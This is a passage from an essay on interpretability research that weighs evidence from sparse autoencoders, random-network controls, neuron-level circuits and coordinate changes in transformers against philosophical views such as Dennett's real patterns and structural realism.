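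Someone who sees only the activations has a harder task than the network. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 give the same activations as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. Choosing between them requires an assumption, usually that as few directions as possible are active.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns this assumption into a training objective. Its first half, the encoder, converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of strengths z, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, plus a constant:

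x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on form the dictionary, and each belongs to one unit of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training reduces on average over many texts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the units, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Dictionaries often have 16 to 64 times as many units as there are numbers in x.

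This design assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, that few of them contribute at once, and that none contributes negatively. The researcher also chooses the number of units, which can change the features that training finds. In the three-feature example, when the first two features are both present, a dictionary of f₁, f₂ and f₃ needs two units at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A fourth unit pointing along f₁ + f₂, which also has length 1, can reconstruct the same activations alone with a penalty of only λ. If the pair is common enough, training favors a unit for the combination even if the network always uses the two features separately.

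Because the researcher chooses the size of a dictionary beforehand, that size can't tell us how many features a network has.

### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right directions when superposition is known to be present. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity.

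When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types reproduced about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, all four types reproduced 71 percent of the variation. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. A method can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss nearly all of the true features.

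This test is hard, perhaps harder than the real task. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active directions disturb a readout by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44, which is almost as bad as the 0.5 in the plane. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small network from Google, has 2,304 dimensions, and the same calculation for 160 active directions gives 0.26. But nobody has a list of the true directions in Gemma, so researchers rely on indirect scores.

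To test how informative those scores are, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma with some parts held at or near random values. One version had a random dictionary, another had a random encoder, and in a third, each dictionary direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. These versions scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
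|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Having units that a short description fits | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the network | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But the baselines were only partly random. In the first two versions, the other half of the autoencoder was trained freely, and in the third, training could still supply up to 36 percent of each direction's squared length. So the result shows that an autoencoder can score well on these tests without learning much about which directions are right, not that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing about the network.

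### Autoencoders on random networks

A different control randomizes the network's weights but trains the autoencoder as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those networks with random weights. In some of the random versions, the weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights. The random networks have learned nothing and predict text very poorly.

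They then had a language model describe what activates each unit, and tested whether the model could use the description to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones. In the largest network, descriptions of units from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained version. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random numbers. In the smallest networks, the trained version scored higher than the random ones.

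The control suggests why random networks do so well. In most of the random versions, the word "bridge" still enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers always treat that list in the same way. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Then

W(z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃) = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + z₃(Wf₃)

The layer changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder that could find the three features before the layer may also find them after it. The features are real, but they come from the text, and the network has done nothing useful with them. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that random layers can make this kind of structure more pronounced, but they leave open which effect matters more.

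Trained and random networks did differ in how many different words activated a unit. This variety increased in later layers of the trained networks, while most units in the random ones stayed tied to one word or a few. A unit that responds only to "bridge" is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, compared with one that responds to many ways of referring to the same bridge. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but object that the usual average scores don't show it.

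### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this control a general rule. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance results, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

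The paper treats an explanation of a network as an estimate from a limited sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. It should therefore come with a margin of error and a null hypothesis, which here means a statement of what the method would report if the network had not learned the thing in question. One way to test this is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network. If c of them score at least as well as the real network, then

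p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

If none of 100 copies does as well as the original, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is about 0.31, and the finding could easily be an artefact.

The paper applies this test to probes. In BERT, an older language network, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But their performance at each layer was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia network. The numbers that represent the words on entry already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation, and random layers lowered this to 38 percent. By the end of the network, trained layers did clearly better than random ones, so this network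 learns some geography beyond what those initial numbers contain.

The information can still be present when the test is failed. BERT's activations reveal whether a review is positive, partly because words such as "awful" reveal it and even layers with random weights pass this on. The test isolates what training has added, which someone needs to know before crediting the network with a mechanism.

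The paper acknowledges that passing this test is a low bar, because a randomised copy is only one rival and several incompatible explanations could all beat it. It therefore asks researchers to report every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. In reply to realists, it argues that identifying the network's true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Realists can accept this, since it specifies the evidence they need. The paper also warns pragmatists that a method that reveals nothing about the network can score well on a benchmark of usefulness if the benchmark has no control.

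Its own position is closer to pragmatism, because it holds that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. But it adds that the best explanation is an objective matter once researchers have fixed which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The two camps therefore disagree about less than their slogans suggest.

### Different seeds and different sizes

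Researchers can also train the same autoencoder twice, changing only the seed, which sets its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for an autoencoder with about 131,000 units, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30 percent of the units were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features "truly used" by the network.

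TopK autoencoders varied more between seeds than those trained with the penalty, even though TopK recovered the true directions best in artificial data. Perhaps TopK works well when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations only roughly fit that description.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a unit as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity to the unit's own was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. Many units reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

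Removing the stable units also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. Unstable units tended to track superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3 percent for stable units.

The gap between 30 and 75 percent may be due to the different networks or to the dictionaries, one of which was eight times as large as the other. The matching rule is a less likely cause, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they allowed each unit only one partner. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that units change with dictionary size. So disagreements like the one over the fourth unit seem to occur in practice.

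Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units from different seeds lie in much the same region of activation space. These units may be different ways of dividing up something that every autoencoder detects. But the region effectively spans about 60 percent of the available dimensions, so the agreement is rather loose.

Even perfect stability would be limited evidence that the units belong to the network. The 96 autoencoders share assumptions and training data, so they resemble one experiment repeated 96 times. Any structure that comes from the text itself, like the structure that survives in a random network, would also be the same for every seed.

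### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons offer a check that doesn't depend on a dictionary. Engineers choose how many there are, and researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because circuits built from them seemed far too large to understand.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this impression partly to an unfair comparison. Earlier studies compared autoencoder units with the output of an MLP layer, which already mixes the contributions of the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's importance then closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

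They tested this on grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the network should prefer "like" to "likes". Let m be the strength of its preference for the right form. Arora and colleagues kept only the neurons with the largest estimated effects and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

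where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as all the neurons together. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should give 0. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to both ideal scores.

Arora and colleagues also repeated, in Llama, the experiment in which Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these groups changed the answer. Transcoder features in Haiku and the network's own neurons in Llama therefore led to a similar intermediate step. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies used different networks, and both ranked their units by a method that freezes attention.

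### One job per neuron

The neurons in a small circuit could still each have several unrelated jobs, but Cammarata argues that few neurons do. Besides the 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job, he estimates that about 7 percent have two related jobs and that researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

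The estimate rose from 1.7 to 90 percent, so it clearly depends heavily on how one measures, although the networks have changed too. Cammarata can explain some of the rise. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it often fires just before the word "boat", which the researchers missed because their tool showed only the preceding text. This kind of explanation is valuable because it identifies what was wrong with the old tool.

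He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that gradually came to respond to more things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs look unrelated, but they share a history. But an ingenious person can find a link between almost any two things. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1 responds to a V shape they share. Showing the neuron V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars could test this.

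His best evidence comes from retraining that image network with an improved architecture at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. He reports that neurons in a small version cover broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main way of saving space, they should combine unrelated things instead. This evidence is more informative than the 90 percent figure because the two hypotheses predict different results, but it still relies on people's judgement of what belongs together.

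Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing". Chris Potts of Stanford University told *MIT Technology Review* that the essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda said it was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture.

### Goodfire's measurements and their critics

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire supplied more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" network, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of these neurons' activations to zero raised the network's loss by only 2.9 percent.

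AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. A judge that saw only a description could tell, with 95 percent accuracy, a text that activates the neuron from a random one. After the results on random transformers, this isn't very impressive. Two further tests are harder to dismiss:

- Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that was possible to repair. A random network has no useful performance to damage, so the description has to capture something that matters to the trained one.
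- The agents used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a successful prediction about inputs that nobody had tried, although neurons in a random network might pass the same test.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really have several meanings. They also found that descriptions work best for strong activations, so a good description may capture little of what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

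inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the figure of 92.2 percent comes from a single network. The group tested 23 networks and measured how many neurons each has to keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest network to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rises in every family of ordinary, "dense" networks.

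| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's reduction had also excluded one group of neurons, which is active on every token. With that group included, the network kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent.

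These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "like" and "likes" is one narrow task, whereas a low loss requires good predictions for every kind of text. Needing 286,000 neurons means that a complete account of even one prediction could be enormous, however clear the labels, but it does not show that any of the neurons lacks a clear function.

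The group also found that much of the apparent tidiness in two mixture-of-experts networks comes from sorting the inputs. Neurons in such networks look unusually selective, but they see only the tokens that the network sends them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet checked this in Goodfire's network, where the sorting depends much less on what the token is.

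testingthewaters has a related worry about the choice of texts. Interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in situations they had not foreseen, and a neuron's label may hold only for the kind of text that researchers used to find it.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by asking what a neuron contributes to the output, whatever made it fire. They use an instrument called the J-lens. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, one nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages the result over many texts. This gives a matrix J for that layer. If v is a neuron's output vector and U is the table that the network uses to turn its final stream into scores for tokens, then

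UJv

estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token.

In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This result is striking, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author has two unrelated triggers, but it isn't counted as adding two concepts because its output is the same for both. The lens also describes contributions in terms of tokens, so it could miss a concept that no token expresses well.

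The finding still counts against the idea that neurons are arbitrary bundles. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen for their meaning steer a network about as well as trained methods do, though they are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of networks near full capacity, but not among their neurons. The stream needs much more compression. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 442,368 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Linsefors thinks overlap among the neurons as well would create too much interference.

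Some researchers at Anthropic still disagree about neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe them as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They add that even a perfect list of features would not make a network's weights easy to read. Features have to interact through the narrow residual stream, so a large weight can connect two features that never occur together.

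If Linsefors is right, the evidence on autoencoders conflicts less with the evidence on neurons than it seems to. The studies of random baselines, random transformers and 96 seeds all used the residual stream, where one would expect overlapping directions and several ways of separating them.

### How far the methods agree

The methods have not yet converged on the same units by the standard that the evidence for atoms met. Perrin could compare values of one quantity, Avogadro's number, from different methods. Interpretability has no such quantity, because researchers choose the number of units in a dictionary and engineers choose the number of neurons in a network. Arora and colleagues found circuits of similar size using dictionary units and neurons, but circuits of the same size can have nothing else in common.

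The methods agree more about intermediate steps, such as the one from a city to its state in both Haiku and Llama. This supports the claim that language networks can answer such questions in two steps, but gives much weaker support to any claim about which parts of the network perform the intermediate step.

A closer parallel to Perrin's comparison would use a single network. One team could use an autoencoder to find units for "Texas" while another looked for neurons for the same concept, with neither team seeing the other's results. If both were describing the same part, the neurons' combined contribution to the stream should point in nearly the same direction as the autoencoder's units, and removing the neurons should stop those units from activating on new prompts. The teams would have to repeat the test for many concepts and on randomised copies of the network. A similar match in the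 randomised copies would show that the agreement came from the text.

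## Where the contrast fails for distributed networks

If two teams look for "Texas" in the same network, both assume that it has a part for Texas. Physicists around 1900 could usually make a similar assumption. When they argued about whether a mechanism was only a model, they were arguing about separate, invisible parts that each did something in a particular place. A network that spreads its work over many neurons may not have parts like this, which makes it less clear what it means to say that an explanation describes the network's real constitution.

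### Disputes about visible parts

Before Perrin's experiments, people disagreed about whether molecules existed. But nobody doubts that the 18 Lion King neurons exist, so people who disagree about the group are disputing a pattern in numbers they can all look up.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses John Conway's Game of Life to show how such a dispute can arise. The game takes place on a grid of squares, or cells, which are either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider":

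```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
. . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
# # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
. . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

After four steps the same shape reappears one square down and one to the right. So we can predict, without working out any of the cells in between, that a lone glider will be 100 squares down and 100 to the right after 400 steps. But no cell has moved, because cells are fixed squares. Dennett asks whether there are really gliders that move, or only patterns of cells. Looking more closely at the grid can't settle this, because we can already see the state of every cell.

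Unlike a claim about molecules, a claim about a group of neurons doesn't add anything to the list of what exists. A layer of 12,288 neurons contains 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible groups, all of which exist, so the only question is which ones are worth singling out. Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing to single out. According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions, the units of a sparse autoencoder and the nodes of a circuit, and this reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

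Ayonrinde and Jaburi would object that features are as unseen as subatomic particles. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between how a machine physically carries out a computation and which algorithm it follows. Full access to a network shows us only how it physically carries out the computation. This is true, but it shows only that patterns can be hard to find. The prime factors of a long number can also take years to find, and nobody thinks of them as its hidden ingredients.

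A better objection is that people can be wrong about parts they can see. Someone who knew the position of every atom in a car could still be wrong about which piece changes the gears. Similarly, we could know every activation in a network and still be wrong that a certain group of neurons gets it from the film to Simba. So even when nothing is hidden, there is still a contrast between a model and a claim about constitution, but both are now claims about how known things work together. The gearbox is an easy case, though, because it has a casing and only a few connections to the rest of the car, so a mechanic can lift it out.

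### Changing the coordinates

Much of a transformer has no such casings. Suppose one stage of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and the next stage multiplies the result by another table, V. The numbers in the middle are h = Wx, and the output is y = Vh. Now take any table R that has an inverse, and replace W with RW and V with VR⁻¹. The numbers in the middle become Rh, but the output is

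y = (VR⁻¹)(RW)x = VWx

which is the same as before for every input.

For example, let h be (5, 0) and let the next stage compute 2h₁ + h₂, which is 10. Let R turn the plane by about 37 degrees:

R(h₁, h₂) = (0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂)

This changes (5, 0) into (4, −3). The compensated next stage computes 2.2 times the first number minus 0.4 times the second, which is 8.8 + 1.2 = 10 again.

The residual stream is in this position, because layers write to it and read from it with tables of weights. Networks such as Qwen3 also rescale the stream according to its overall length. This limits R to changes that preserve length, such as rotations, but there are infinitely many of those. If we apply the same rotation at every layer and adjust the weights to match, we get a second network that gives the same answers with different numbers throughout its stream. A researcher who found that the seventh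 number stood for French in the first network might not find this in the second. The architecture therefore gives no reason to treat any particular set of directions in the stream as its natural parts.

Neurons are different because each applies a nonlinear function to its own number. Suppose two neurons replace negative numbers with zero. They leave (5, 0) unchanged, and the next stage gives 10. If we first rotate (5, 0) to (4, −3), the neurons change it to (4, 0), and the next stage gives 8.8, even with its weights adjusted for the rotation. No other adjustment of the later weights would generally fix this for every input, because the original function bends where h₁ or h₂ crosses zero, while the rotated one bends along other lines. We can still renumber such neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, but we can't mix them, so in this sense the architecture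 does single out neurons.

It doesn't follow that each neuron stores one thing. In the small network that computed a + b + 2c, for instance, S was half the sum of two activations. The dispute about superposition is over how often large networks do this.

Some directions in the stream are not arbitrary, even though the stream can be rotated freely. Suppose one neuron adds a vector v to the stream and a later neuron reads the stream with weights w. The strength of the connection is w·v. After a rotation R, it is (wR⁻¹)(Rv), which is the same number. A direction that matters because certain neurons write to it and others read from it rotates along with their weights, so the connections between them stay the same. Only claims about particular entries in the stream depend on the choice of coordinates.

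Researchers can also choose measurements that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the residual streams of full Pythia networks with those of the same networks cut down to a copying circuit, using a similarity score that no rotation can change. The median score was at least 0.93 out of 1. The coordinate argument therefore rules out one careless way of naming parts, but anyone who names a direction still has to justify that choice by how the rest of the network uses the direction.

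### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

In a mechanical model, we can normally point to the part that produces an effect. In Maxwell's model, for example, small particles where two vortices meet carry rotation from one to the other. Yavuz tested whether anything like this holds for groups of neurons in small language networks. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to try them all.

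The main experiment used two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle. Another question asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, which requires going from the tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate one. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the network was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" In the *Lion King* riddle, a margin below zero meant that the answer had flipped from Scar to Simba.

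| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons that flip an answer, over all questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two groups with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

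The full group was rarely necessary, and often either of two non-overlapping parts of it was enough. This happened mostly when the network's confidence was low. Of the flipped questions with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had two such parts, compared with 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this link exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one of the networks.

Simple arithmetic would produce the same link. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by exactly 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four of them flip the answer. There are 495 such groups of four, and the 12 neurons can be split into three such groups with no overlap. If the margin starts at 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. Only the starting margin differs between the two cases. The real neurons behaved roughly like this. Adding up their separate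 effects and scaling the total down slightly accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets. Asking which four neurons caused "Simba" may therefore make no more sense than asking which votes decided an election won 60 to 40.

So non-overlapping groups are weak evidence that a network has several mechanisms for the same answer, but stronger evidence against calling any one group the cause.

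A separate experiment casts doubt on the usual checks. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for ten such questions:

- Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27 percent, while random neurons had almost no effect.
- Their separate effects added up almost perfectly.
- The pattern of effects carried over to rephrased questions, and the same neurons lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions.

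But when he gave the neurons the activations they had on other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The activations typically differed by only 0.12 from one question to another, while their usual size was about 2.5. The network depends on these neurons to answer correctly, but their activations carry little information about which capital to name.

The neurons in the two-step questions were more specific. They had little effect on other questions, even when given those questions' matching activations. But part of their effect also came from disruption alone. When Yavuz filled them with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85 to 92 percent, compared with more than 150 percent for the matching activations. A control with random neurons would not have revealed this disruption.

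Yavuz got these results from small networks. He chose the neurons mainly for their individual strength and changed them only at the last position in the text. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

One can object that physicists never needed every cause to have a single location. Billions of molecules each contribute a little to the pressure in a jar, and the claim that gases consist of molecules is still true. This objection seems right to me in substance, because spreading an effect over many parts doesn't make the parts unreal.

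It does count against locating a network's processing in a small group of neurons, as people do when they say that 18 neurons are the network's knowledge of *The Lion King*.

### Parts that take over for one another

Deleting a part can also change what the other parts do. Yavuz cites two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues found that deleting the main attention heads makes backup heads take over. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate for deleted earlier ones, which they called the Hydra effect.

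Suppose part A normally adds 3 to the margin, and part B adds nothing but would add 2.5 if A were missing.

| What the researcher deletes | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |

Someone who deletes one part at a time will conclude that A matters little and B not at all, even though A alone produces the output in an ordinary run.

Researchers can keep B from compensating by holding it at its normal value of zero while they delete A. The margin then falls by the full 3. So A did make a definite contribution on this occasion, but self-repair makes deletion alone a poor way to measure it. The 0.5 figure is also correct, as a measure of how much the network needs A. A clock without spare wheels needs each wheel that does the work. In a network, a part can contribute a lot even when the network needs it only a little, so "the part responsible" is ambiguous until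 someone specifies whether they mean contribution or need.

Brains present a similar difficulty. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the Harvard neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky recalls tracing signals step by step through the retina and the song system of zebra finches, then finding this approach hard to apply to the cortex. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper about language networks and linguistics, argues that if a grammatical ability required a circuit that carried out some function exactly, we would not find that ability in a brain or a large artificial network.

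### Real patterns

Several philosophers have looked for a position between "the parts exist" and "the parts are a useful fiction". Dennett's begins with how much one has to write down. It takes 900 bits to describe a picture of 900 black or white dots one by one, and for a random picture nothing shorter will usually do. But if the picture shows five black bars with some dots the wrong colour, we can describe the bars and then list the corrections. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong at random, the corrections need about

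900 × (−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p)) bits

This comes to 73 bits if 1 percent of the dots are wrong, 730 if 25 percent are, and the full 900 if half are, at which point nothing remains of the bars.

Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. People can also use such a pattern to predict better than chance. Gliders pass this test easily. A group of neurons would pass if treating it as a unit let us describe or predict the network's behaviour with fewer numbers, but a random group of 18 is unlikely to do this.

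This suits distributed networks because a pattern needs no particular location. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* uses Dennett's example of the belief that the moon is not made of cheese. Most people hold this belief without having thought about it, so there may be nothing in their heads that corresponds to it. Attributing it to them still helps predict what they will say. The paper suggests that the rules of grammar could be real in a language network in the same way.

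A drawback of Dennett's view is that rival patterns can both be real. He imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who uses a more complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, though they disagree about which data are pattern and which are noise. He also describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, each of which makes occasional mistakes. He thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running.

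Such ties are compatible with a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, mentioned in the Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, that the optimal description of a process is essentially unique in their theory of prediction. The proof covers only descriptions that predict as well as possible. Jones chooses to predict a little worse in return for a simpler pattern, as does anyone who explains a network with a short algorithm.

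Dennett's test also leaves out how a pattern was produced, which interpretability researchers want to know. He shows that two processes can produce nearly the same bars. One prints perfect bars and then adds noise. The other scatters dots more densely in some places and repeatedly sets their colours by a vote among neighbouring dots, until edges appear. The edges fall in slightly different places, so one can tell the processes apart, but Dennett says it can be rational to ignore the difference. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to describe the picture, but it doesn't help a researcher choosing between the Clock and the Pizza, who wants to know which process produced the result.

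We can raise the question again by applying the test to a network's activations as well as its answers, so that an explanation has to compress the intermediate steps too. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, that a system properly instantiates a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. Taking half the sum of two activations is a short translation, but a non-linear alignment with many fitted numbers is not, which gives us a reason to dismiss the algorithms that such alignments find in untrained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compression is still not the same as understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't explain it.

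### What the rival explanations share

Structural realists would look for what the rivals have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall introduced the position into current debate in 1989 to explain how a successful theory could be wrong about what exists. Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether, and Maxwell's theory replaced this with the electromagnetic field. Drawing on Poincaré, Worrall argued that much of the mathematical structure survived the change, so we should believe in that structure rather than in either theory's account of what light is.

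The copying circuits in the Pythia networks offer a direct test of the idea that the real mechanism is what all adequate circuits share. If it is, the shared connections should be able to copy on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections common to all five conditions kept 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest network, but only 14 percent in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions kept nearly all of it in the four larger networks. So the strict version of the idea fails for the largest network, and the version that works requires choosing how many conditions a connection must appear in.

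The failure may have a harmless cause. Suppose one step in the copying can take either of two equally good routes, and each search keeps one of them at random. Five searches will all keep the same route only once in 16 times, so the step will usually be missing from the connections the circuits share, even though every circuit carries it out. A structural realist can reply that we should compare circuits by the steps they carry out rather than by their connections.

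The reply is sensible, but it makes the shared structure more abstract, and structure that is too abstract is easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman observed that, given enough objects, one can always define some relation between them that has the required structure. Claiming that the structure exists therefore amounts to claiming only that there are enough objects, unless one specifies which relations count. For a network, the obvious candidates are the causal relations that interventions reveal, but then we must again ask which interventions to use and at what level of detail.

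Structural realism also loses part of its point in a network. Under structural realism, physicists should believe in the structure but remain doubtful about the nature of whatever has it. A neuron has no further nature to doubt, because once we know its function and its weights, we know everything about it that affects the computation. And believing in shared structure doesn't require realism, since van Fraassen defends a structuralism without it. Structural realism supports trusting what rival circuits agree on, but it doesn't settle whether the network has parts.

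### Parts as a matter of degree

Herbert Simon suggested in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that having parts is a matter of degree. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The temperature evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms, so over short periods we can understand each room without considering the others.

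Suppose A and B interact with a strength of 10, as do C and D, and the other four pairs interact with a strength of 0.1 each. Dividing the system into A–B and C–D keeps 20 out of 20.4, or 98 percent, of the interaction inside the parts. If all six pairs interact equally, the same division keeps only a third, and so does any other division into pairs.

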